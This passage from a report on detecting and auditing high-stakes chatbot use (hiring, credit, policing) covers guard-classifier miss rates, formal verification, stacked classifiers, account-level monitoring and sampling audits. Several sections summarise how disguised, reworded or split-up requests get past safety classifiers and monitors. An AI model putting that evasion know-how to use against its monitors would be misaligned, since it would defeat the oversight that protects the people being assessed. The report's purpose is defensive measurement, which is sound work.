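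These figures can reflect both how familiar the attacks are and what share of the prompts are harmless. About 500 of the public prompts are harmless, compared with ten of the new ones, so a guard model that rarely flags anything scores better on the public set whether or not the attacks are familiar. Young also gives each model's accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately, which is enough to estimate miss rates. The ranges below allow for any number of correct answers on the ten harmless new prompts.

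| Guard model | Loss in accuracy (points) | Harmful public prompts missed | Harmful new prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 57.2 | 9–10% | 64–71% |
| WildGuard-7B | 45.6 | 15–16% | 56–63% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 37.9 | 17–18% | 50–57% |
| LlamaGuard 3 8B | 26.2 | 78–79% | 73–81% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 6.5 | 49–51% | 47–54% |

The three best guard models missed harmful prompts about three to seven times as often when the prompts were new. LlamaGuard 3 missed nearly four in five harmful prompts whether or not they were new, so its 26.2-point loss comes almost entirely from the mix of prompts. The model with the smallest loss missed about half of the harmful prompts in both cases, so it was not especially robust either.

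The reason for the higher miss rates is uncertain. The guard models may have trained on the public prompts, or the new prompts may be harder, since Young wrote them to get past guard models. There are also few new prompts, so the margin of error is about eight points. The group most relevant to hiring is 28 harmful requests worded like ordinary corporate work, and the guard models let through 87% of them on average.

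### Whether a hiring purpose is easier to hide

Both studies concern harmful requests. A request to rank job applicants is usually lawful, which in some ways makes its purpose easier to hide. A chatbot will normally rank applicants for anyone who asks, so a recruiter has to get past only the classifier, while an attacker must also get past the chatbot's training to refuse. Few people have an innocent reason to ask for what an attacker wants, but students, job seekers and careers advisers make requests similar to a recruiter's, so leaving out a small detail may be enough to hide the recruiter's purpose.

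Other considerations suggest that evasion would be harder or less likely. In an experiment on spam, Hardt and colleagues note that a spammer can hardly remove the link to a malicious site, because the message would then serve no purpose. Similarly, a recruiter needs the chatbot to compare real people on real criteria, and a lender needs an answer about a particular borrower's finances. The more of these details they withhold, the less useful the answer is. Recruiters and lenders also repeat the task every week, which leaves a pattern that a single request does not. Many of them can buy software made for the task, so they have less reason than an attacker to persist.

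A hiring purpose is probably easier to hide in one conversation than across a year of use. The Gemini study's miss rate of 20% to 40% is therefore more likely to be too low than too high for deliberate concealment in a single chat.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Tests show only how a classifier handles the disguises that someone has tried. Formal verification proves that a classifier will flag every input in a defined set. In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) applied this method to a classifier's last step, the weighted sum that turns a list of numbers into a score.

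They collected these lists for known harmful texts and drew a box around them, with a lowest value l_i and a highest value u_i for each number. The lowest total anywhere in the box is then easy to calculate:

lowest total = b + sum over i of min(w_i × l_i, w_i × u_i)

Suppose there are two numbers with weights 2 and −1, and b is 0. If the first number ranges from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 1, the lowest total is 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1, which gives a score of 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, the classifier provably flags every point in the box. If the first number can be as low as 0, the lowest total is −1, which gives a score of 0.27, so the classifier misses some points in the box.

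Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers to detect toxic language and built boxes from 10,000 toxic texts. The proof failed for every classifier. This isn't very surprising, because the classifiers gave some of those texts scores as low as 0.002, and a box can't pass if it contains a text the classifier missed.

The researchers also fitted bell curves to the same points and calculated what share of each curve lay above the threshold. The share was 90% for a classifier based on GPT-2, 80% for one based on Llama-3.1-8B and 55% for one based on BERT. Lowering the BERT classifier's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 raised its share to 100%, but its test results imply that it flagged 59 of 100 harmless texts at that threshold.

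Even a successful proof would cover only the region drawn around known examples. It would not show which sentences produce points in that region, because the proof leaves out the language model that turns text into numbers. A request disguised in a new way could produce a point outside the region, where the proof guarantees nothing. If a chatbot's maker said its hiring classifier was formally verified this way, a regulator should ask which ranking requests were used to define the region.

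### Several classifiers at once

A company can make evasion harder by running more than one classifier and flagging a conversation if any of them does. The selected Gemini probe alone misses 42.5% of newly disguised requests, and Gemini 2.5 Flash alone misses 20.7%. If their errors were unrelated, together they would miss about 9%. If every disguise that got past Flash also got past the probe, they would miss 20.7%, the same as Flash alone. The pair could also raise more false alarms, wrongly flagging up to 21% of the short, harmless security questions.

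Classifiers that read the same text tend to fail together. In the study by Young, 291 prompts, most of them attacks, got past at least seven of the ten guard models. If the models' errors were unrelated, their individual miss rates would imply about 140 such prompts.

Specialised classifiers may help more. Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, found that single guard models struggled to cover 15 categories of harm, so they used a first model to send each conversation to a specialist model. Employment, credit and law enforcement could each have their own specialist, but if a user disguises the subject, the first model might choose the wrong one.

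### Signals from the whole account

Account records are harder to disguise than messages. *Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (2026) tested this on automated social media accounts. When the researchers rewrote the bots' posts to resemble human ones, the AUROC of a text classifier fell from 0.842 to 0.785. The AUROC of a classifier that used only the accounts' behaviour, which the rewriting did not change, stayed at 0.981.

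*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested whether classifiers could detect chatbot users who had split harmful tasks into innocent-looking parts. It compared scoring single requests with scoring a user's history, for which the classifier kept up to 30 of the user's most suspicious requests and read them together. Using the history raised the AUROC from 0.71 to 0.86 for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 for a smaller guard model. The method would also help with the manager who spreads her hiring over three chats for no particular reason. It worked less well when harmful requests were a small part of the history, as hiring would be for someone who also uses the chatbot for recipes and emails.

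A company can also pool evidence from several accounts. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), a monitor that did this caught 65.8% of hacking tasks split across accounts, compared with 55% for a monitor that read one conversation at a time. Both had a false-positive rate of 1.47%, with 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one. The advantage shrank as the share of harmless traffic grew, so it might be small if only one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes.

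All of this depends on knowing which accounts belong together. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) notes that stronger identity checks make this easier but reduce access and privacy. Such checks are easier to justify for a recruitment firm's business account than for everyone who uses a free chatbot.

### Penalties for a misstated purpose

A company that asks users what a doubtful conversation is for could also penalise false answers, which would make disguising a conversation less worthwhile. If a false answer saves a recruiter two hours, and the company detects one false answer in 20, the penalty must cause the recruiter more than 40 hours of extra work to remove the incentive. Losing a business account might cause that much work, but losing a free account that takes a minute to replace would not. This reasoning is theoretical, and the effect of such penalties on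 miss rates is unknown.

Penalties also require better evidence than a flag. If high-stakes use is rare, most flags are false, and automatic suspensions would mainly affect people who had done nothing wrong. According to *Computing Strategic Responses to Non-Linear Classifiers* (2025), stricter classifiers can also misclassify some honest people, who then have to manipulate the classifier themselves or accept the wrong result. A careers adviser who gets a warning every time she helps a student with a CV would soon learn to leave out the details that trigger it, making her conversations harder to distinguish from a recruiter's.

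## What deployed chatbots show and how to audit them

Misses are harder to count on a live chatbot than on a test set, because nobody has labelled the conversations in advance. Studies of chatbot use give a rough idea of how common high-stakes use is, but to find the miss rate, someone has to check conversations the classifier did not flag.

### How common high-stakes use is

No published study appears to give the share of conversations that inform a decision about a job applicant, a borrower or a suspect. The large usage studies sort conversations by topic or type of work, and none of their categories matches high-stakes use.

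In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) classified a representative sample of ChatGPT conversations up to July 2025. More than 70% of use was unrelated to work, up from 53%. Practical guidance, information seeking and writing together made up nearly 80% of conversations. The Antwerp manager's requests could fall under writing or practical guidance, the same categories as other people's cover letters and workout plans.

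Anthropic's studies of its chatbot Claude are closer to what a regulator needs, because they match conversations to tasks in O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Handa, Tamkin and colleagues matched a million conversations to nearly 20,000 of these tasks in *Which Economic Tasks are Performed with AI?* (2025). The March 2026 edition of Anthropic's Economic Index reported that management tasks had grown from 3% to 5% of Claude.ai conversations by February. The June edition put them at about 4% of sessions.

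These figures do not set an upper limit on conversations about hiring, credit and policing. Management tasks include investment memos and replies to customers, while most recruiters and loan officers are in another occupational group, business and finance. It is also hard to tell from a task label who is asking. As Handa and colleagues point out, a question about nutrition may come from a dietitian or someone on a diet, and a question about a CV is just as ambiguous. Their study also left out business customers, who probably include most of the recruitment firms and lenders.

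Open chat logs have the same problem. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from people who received free access to a chatbot. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) sorts WildChat's Australian conversations into ten domains, including "work/employment" and "legal/government". A manager choosing staff and an applicant preparing for an interview could both fall under "work/employment", and "legal/government" could include both a police officer and someone contesting a parking fine.

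The 1% share for the three fields together is therefore an assumption. It is probably high for a consumer chatbot, since all management tasks make up about 4% of Claude sessions, but it could be far too low for a product that recruiters use.

### How the studies checked their labels

The usage studies use language models to label conversations, and most checked the labels on only 100 to 200 examples. OpenAI states that its researchers did not read users' messages, so the ChatGPT study checked its classifiers on WildChat. Thoughtful Technologist's critique of the study, *How People Use ChatGPT*, reports that this check used 149 conversations and that the human annotators often disagreed with one another.

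Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in a study also called *How People Use ChatGPT*, collected 202,590 conversations donated by 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. One of the researchers labelled 194 of them without knowing the model's answers.

| Study | What the labels describe | Conversations checked | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatterji and colleagues | Topic | 149 | 0.46 (between people) |
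| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Work, coursework or personal use | 194 | 0.82 (model and person) |
| Roy Chowdhury and Garimella | Asking, doing or expressing | 194 | 0.55 (model and person) |
| *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* | Domain | 100 | 0.715 (model and people) |

A classifier can have a reasonable overall kappa and still perform poorly on an uncommon category. The model recognised 78% of the donated conversations in which people mainly expressed feelings or personal matters, but only 35% of the conversations it put in this category belonged there. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella therefore treat the model's count for this category as an upper limit. High-stakes use is probably much rarer, so a raw count of it would be even less reliable.

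Most of these methods would also miss drift. To save money, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella assigned OpenAI's topics using only the first five turns of each conversation. In the Antwerp conversation, the fifth turn is the request to put three CVs in the same layout, so the label would not reflect the later summaries, the question about worrying histories or the ranking. When a conversation covers several domains, *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026), a Microsoft study, assigns it only the domain with the strongest evidence.

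Chatterji and colleagues' method is better suited to detecting drift. They used a model to label individual messages and gave it the previous ten messages as context, partly because many people keep a single conversation going and jump between subjects. With labels like these, a company could count the conversations that contain at least one high-stakes message, wherever it appears.

### What providers forbid and what they detect

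The largest providers already restrict the use of their models in decisions about people, mostly by requiring human review. OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 forbid customers to automate high-stakes decisions without human review in areas including employment, credit and law enforcement. Google has a similar rule for automated decisions that could seriously harm someone's rights. Anthropic's policy of September 2025 requires review by a qualified professional, and disclosure that AI was involved, for consumer-facing uses such as CV screening and loan approval. It also bans some criminal justice uses, such as parole decisions. Providers revise these policies often, so a regulator should check the current versions.

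Even a perfect classifier for high-stakes use could not enforce the rules on human review. The conversation is the same whether the manager reads the ranking and then goes through the CVs herself, which counts as review, or copies the top two names into an invitation, which arguably does not. None of the three companies appears to say publicly that it detects when an ordinary chat turns into a hiring, credit or police decision.

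The most informative published check of live classifiers concerns other kinds of misuse. In *Clio* (2024), Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe a system that groups Claude conversations by subject and summarises each group. They had a language model rate how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 5, then compared each group's average rating with how often Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged it. The correlation was 0.71. Groups with high ratings and few flags pointed to possible misses, while groups with low ratings and many flags pointed to false alarms.

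Requests for help with CVs and job applications set off many false alarms. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the personal details in these documents made the requests look like attempts to track someone, which Anthropic forbids. A new hiring classifier could easily make the same mistake, since CVs appear in both applicants' and employers' conversations.

The possible misses included translations of sexually explicit text. The classifiers also flagged only 31% of conversations in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and 60% in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content. Miss rates can't be calculated directly from these percentages, because some conversations in each group may have been acceptable. The comparison also treats the language model's ratings as correct. Those ratings matched human ratings fairly well, with a rank correlation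 of 0.84 on 200 conversations.

OpenAI runs two systems that resemble a drift detector. Since September 2025, ChatGPT has passed some sensitive conversations to a model that reasons for longer, and since January 2026 it has estimated whether a user is under 18. OpenAI does not appear to have published both a miss rate and a false-positive rate for either system on live traffic. Adults whom the age system wrongly treats as minors can verify their age. Similarly, a hiring classifier could let a careers adviser correct a false alarm.

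### Two police cases

High-stakes use can look like routine office work. In November 2025, Sara Ellis, a federal judge in Chicago, issued an opinion on immigration agents' use of force. She described body-camera footage of an agent who gave ChatGPT a short sentence about an encounter and several images, then asked it to write the narrative for a report. Such a report can help determine whether the force was lawful and whether the person it was used on faces charges. A topic classifier would probably label the request as writing.

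In England, West Midlands Police used a statement from Microsoft's Copilot about an earlier match that never took place in the intelligence behind a ban on Maccabi Tel Aviv supporters at a football match in Birmingham. The chief constable first told MPs that the force did not use AI, then corrected this in January 2026. The decision concerned a group of supporters rather than one suspect, so it falls slightly outside high-stakes use as defined here, but the result of a similar lookup could easily end up in a file on an individual.

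In both cases the chatbot's role became public through official scrutiny of the agencies, not through a provider's classifier.

### How prevalence changes the value of a flag

The best probe in McKenzie and colleagues' experiments caught 43% of high-stakes texts at a 1% false positive rate. If it did equally well on 100,000 live conversations, 1% of them high-stakes, it would flag 430 of the 1,000 high-stakes conversations and miss 570. It would also flag 990 of the 99,000 ordinary ones. Precision, the share of flags that are correct, would be 430 / 1,420, or 30%.

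In general, if π is the prevalence, r the share of high-stakes conversations that the classifier catches and f its false-positive rate, then:

precision = π × r / (π × r + (1 − π) × f)

The table applies the same classifier to three products with 100,000 conversations each.

| Prevalence | Correct flags | False flags | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4,300 | 900 | 5,700 | 83% |
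| 1% | 430 | 990 | 570 | 30% |
| 0.1% | 43 | 999 | 57 | 4% |

The miss rate is 57% in every row. On a recruitment product where one conversation in ten is high-stakes, reviewers would find that most flags were right. They might conclude that the classifier worked well, although it missed more than half of the high-stakes conversations. On a general chatbot where one conversation in 1,000 is high-stakes, about 24 of every 25 flags would be wrong.

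The number of flags is also a poor measure of prevalence. In the middle row, the classifier flags 1.42% of conversations. A company that knows both error rates can correct for them:

prevalence = (share flagged − f) / (r − f) = (0.0142 − 0.01) / (0.43 − 0.01) = 1%

But a small error in the false-positive rate, f, can make the estimate badly wrong. If the true rate is 1.4% instead of 1%, the same 1.42% flag rate implies a prevalence of about 0.05%, a twentieth of the first estimate. Model updates can change the false-positive rate by more than 0.4 percentage points, so a company cannot rely on the correction unless it has recently measured the rate on its own traffic.

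### Sampling the unflagged conversations

A classifier's misses are all among the conversations it did not flag, so an auditor has to read a random sample of those, even though nearly all of them will be about recipes, homework and code. Moderation teams routinely read the flagged conversations, but that only shows the classifier's precision.

Suppose a chatbot has one million conversations in a month. The classifier flags 10,000, and reviewers find that 6,000 of those flags are right. The auditor then reads a random 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations and finds six that are high-stakes. The calculation has three steps:

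1. The share of high-stakes conversations in the sample is 6 / 3,000, or 0.2%.
2. Applied to all 990,000 unflagged conversations, this gives about 1,980 misses.
3. The estimated miss rate is 1,980 / (6,000 + 1,980), or about 25%.

The estimate is imprecise because it depends on only six conversations. The 95% interval for the average count across samples of the same size is about 2.2 to 13.1, which corresponds to about 730 to 4,310 misses. The miss rate could therefore be between 11% and 42%.

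The classifier could still be missing high-stakes conversations even if the auditor found none in a random sample of 3,000 unflagged ones. If 0.1% of the unflagged conversations were high-stakes, such a sample would contain none about 5% of the time. The auditor could therefore say with 95% confidence only that the share is below 0.1%, which allows up to 990 misses and a miss rate of up to 14%.

A larger sample narrows the interval, but slowly. If the auditor read 12,000 unflagged conversations and found 24 high-stakes ones, the estimated miss rate would still be 25%, with an interval of about 17% to 33%. At two minutes per conversation, the work would rise from 100 hours to 400. Reviewers can read far fewer of the flagged conversations. If they read a random 1,000 of the 10,000 and found 600 correct flags, the margin of error in that count would change the estimated miss rate by only about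 one percentage point either way.

The sample also has to cover the right period. In its June report, Anthropic found that personal use rose from around 35% of chats on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends, and that conversations about tax were eight times as common on the day before the US filing deadline as on an average day in May. Conversations about hiring probably also vary by day of the week and season, so a sample from one weekend could miss many of them. Anthropic now samples a small share of conversations continuously, which would suit an audit better than sampling a single week.

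The auditor should also wait until a conversation has been inactive for some time, because an ordinary chat on Monday may contain a ranking request by Thursday. The sample should include sessions in which the chatbot works as an agent, too. According to the same report, the median chat that produced a blog post or article had 13 rounds of messages, whereas the median session in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had one human prompt. A manager who gives an agent a folder of CVs might likewise write only one instruction, and the agent could put the ranking in a file it creates.

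### Reading more where misses are likely

Stratified sampling makes better use of the same 3,000 conversations. The auditor divides the unflagged conversations into groups, called strata, reads a random sample from each and scales up each result separately. One stratum could contain conversations that scored just below the threshold, where misses are probably more common.

In the example, suppose 40,000 of the 990,000 unflagged conversations have scores close to the threshold.

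| Stratum | Conversations | Read | High-stakes found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 40,000 | 900 | 36 | 1,600 |
| All lower scores | 950,000 | 2,100 | 1 | 452 |
| Total | 990,000 | 3,000 | 37 | 2,052 |

The estimated miss rate is 2,052 / 8,052, again about 25%. Dividing the 37 finds by 3,000 would be wrong because the auditor deliberately read far more of the first stratum than its size would justify.

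If the true shares of high-stakes conversations are 4% and 0.04%, the stratified sample has a standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) of about 490 misses, compared with about 810 for a simple random sample of 3,000. To match that precision with random sampling, the auditor would have to read about 8,000 conversations.

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the lower scores. Reading 2,100 conversations in that stratum turned up one miss, which is compatible with a total of anywhere from about ten to 2,500 misses there. The stratum is still worth sampling because classifiers can give very low scores to the texts they miss. An auditor who read only the near misses would never find a group of loan conversations that the classifier had scored at 0.01.

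Scores from a different classifier can help the auditor choose strata, because it may make different mistakes from the live one. The auditor could create one stratum for conversations that a guard model flags as high-stakes and the live classifier does not, another for conversations from recruitment firms' accounts, and another for conversations that contain words such as "applicant" or "creditworthy". As long as the auditor samples randomly within each stratum and knows its size, poorly chosen strata make the estimate less precise but do not bias it.

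### Errors by the reviewers

Label errors distort audits as well as tests. If reviewers wrongly mark one ordinary conversation in 1,000 as high-stakes, they will count about three ordinary conversations as misses in addition to the six real ones, which raises the estimated miss rate from 25% to 33%. A second reviewer can check all nine conversations in under an hour.

High-stakes conversations that reviewers overlook are harder to correct for, because nobody reads them again. Their effect on the estimated miss rate depends on whether reviewers overlook the same share in the flagged and unflagged piles. Suppose they overlook 20% in both. The correct flags fall from 6,000 to 4,800 and the estimated misses from 1,980 to 1,584, so the miss rate is still 25%. But if reviewers read the flagged pile carefully and skim the unflagged one, they may recognise all the correct flags and still overlook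 20% of the misses. The estimated miss rate is then 1,584 / 7,584, or 21%, and the classifier looks better than it is.

The auditor can reduce this problem by mixing the two piles, hiding the flags, and planting some conversations that experts have already labelled. If reviewers recognise only 40 of 50 planted high-stakes conversations, they miss about one in five conversations of that kind. The planted conversations should include slow drifts as well as open requests for a ranking. As in a test, the auditor should report the miss rate under both a strict and a loose reading.

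### Auditing without reading private conversations

Auditing unflagged conversations intrudes on the privacy of people nobody suspects of anything. Conversations about hiring or credit may also contain the CV or bank details of someone who has never used the chatbot. Companies sometimes allow such reading on a small scale. To check Clio's summaries, Tamkin and colleagues reviewed 200 conversations, half chosen at random, without the account data. Reading 3,000 conversations every month would be much more intrusive.

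Alternatively, reviewers could read a summary that a language model has written to leave out names and other private details. The Antwerp conversation could become "a user edits a job advertisement, then asks for a ranking of three applicants", which is enough to label it. In an automated check of 5,000 Claude conversations, Tamkin and colleagues found private information in about 10% of the originals and 1.5% of the summaries. They found none in the descriptions of groups of conversations, which are what Clio's analysts normally see.

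The summaries were accurate for 93% of the random conversations, but their main error was to leave out some of the user's requests in long conversations with several topics, which are the conversations that matter most here. When Clio's model left something out, it usually kept the more harmful requests. A polite request to rank three applicants does not look harmful, so a general summary might omit it. Asking the model specifically whether any part of the conversation compares or assesses people would probably work better.

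Descriptions of whole groups of conversations protect privacy better but are of little use for counting the conversations a classifier misses. Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts, and Tamkin and colleagues warn that it is not useful for finding rare behaviour. Group descriptions also don't guarantee privacy. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) is about extracting private information from the insights such systems produce, and it describes Clio's combination of filters as an attempt to protect privacy.

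A language model could also label every unflagged conversation, with no human reading. The cost would be modest, since Clio's analysis of 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices. But if the model recognised 90% of the 1,980 misses in the example and wrongly marked 1% of the ordinary conversations, it would mark about 11,700 conversations, of which only 15% would be real misses. That count would be useless as an estimate of the miss rate, but the marked conversations would make a good stratum for human reviewers.

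*CorrectGuard* tests a way to audit guard models when people are not allowed to read the text. On 13 public safety datasets, three guard models missed 46% to 59% of the texts they should have flagged, with false-positive rates of 6% to 10%. The researchers then gave another language model the text, the guard model's decision and ten labelled examples, and asked whether the decision was right. This second model found 57% to 73% of the guard models' errors, depending on the guard model and the prompt.

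Some companies promise customers that not even another model will read their text. For this case, the researchers replaced each text with a noisy string of ones and zeros that preserved some of its meaning. A small classifier that used these strings found only 14% to 29% of the errors. *CorrectGuard* recommends using the scores to decide which decisions to check further, not to estimate a guard model's overall accuracy. An auditor could therefore use the scores to define strata, but would still need some conversations with reliable labels.

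Those labels could come from users who agree to share their conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had participants run a program on their own computers to remove names and contact details before upload. But their participants were paid crowdworkers, who were less likely than adults in general to have salaried office jobs. A recruiter who is breaking company rules would probably refuse to take part, so the miss rate measured among volunteers could be lower than the true rate.

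Auditors can also avoid private text by writing their own conversations and running them through the live chatbot from test accounts. If the classifier flags 60 of 100 scripted hiring conversations, it misses 40% of that set. This method tests the whole system, including the current threshold, and is easy to repeat after every update. It does not show how often the classifier misses conversations that real managers write, so auditors still need a sample of real traffic.

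Auditors may be unable to examine some traffic, whatever method they choose. Clio's analyses exclude customers whose contracts prevent Anthropic from keeping their data. If recruitment firms and banks often choose such contracts, an audit would miss many of the most relevant conversations, so the company should state what share of its traffic the estimate covers.

### Asking users to declare their purpose

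A company could avoid some of this guesswork by asking users what they are doing. Their answers can supply facts that the text often lacks, such as whether the person who pasted in a CV is the applicant or the employer. Either could answer "Are you assessing someone else?" in a few seconds.

Asking users what they want help with when they open an account or start a chat would not catch drift. At turn 1, the Antwerp warehouse manager would truthfully say that she wanted help with an advertisement. Her job title would not help much either. *Work at the Frontier* (Chin and Richmond, 2026) compared the stated occupations of ChatGPT users in the United States with the content of more than 800,000 work-related messages. About 61% of the messages concerned generic tasks such as writing emails. Among the more specific messages from people in human resources, 69% concerned tasks that traditionally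 belong to other occupations. If a company treated every conversation from a human resources account as hiring, it would raise many false alarms and still miss the warehouse manager.

It makes more sense for the chatbot to ask its question when a classifier detects a possible change of purpose. Since a question is less disruptive than a refusal, the company can set a lower threshold for asking than for refusing. Suppose the lower threshold catches 82% of high-stakes conversations and flags 10% of ordinary ones. In 100,000 conversations, 1% of them high-stakes, the chatbot would ask its question in 820 high-stakes conversations and 9,900 ordinary ones, or about one in nine of all conversations.

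The benefit depends on how many people answer truthfully.

| Truthful answers from high-stakes users | High-stakes conversations identified (of 1,000) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 738 | 26% |
| 70% | 574 | 43% |
| 50% | 410 | 59% |

If nine in ten people answer truthfully, asking the question cuts the miss rate to less than half of the classifier's 57% on its own at 1% false positives. If only half do, the company has asked more than 10,000 questions and misses slightly more conversations than before. No study appears to have measured how truthfully people answer such a question. People would probably answer more truthfully if "yes" led to a reminder about human review than if it ended the conversation.

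People can also give a wrong answer in good faith. The manager might say she isn't making a hiring decision, because she only asked for a second opinion and will choose the interviewees herself. Asking whether she will use the answer to choose, reject or assess a person would leave less room for this mistake than asking about "high-stakes use". Organisations can be mistaken too, as the first statement from West Midlands Police shows, so an employer's declaration does not establish what its staff are doing.

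A company that relies on declarations has to audit them the same way as flags. Conversations in which the user answered "no" should form their own stratum, along with those in which the chatbot never asked. If reviewers often find rankings of applicants after a "no", the company can reword the question or stop relying on the answer.
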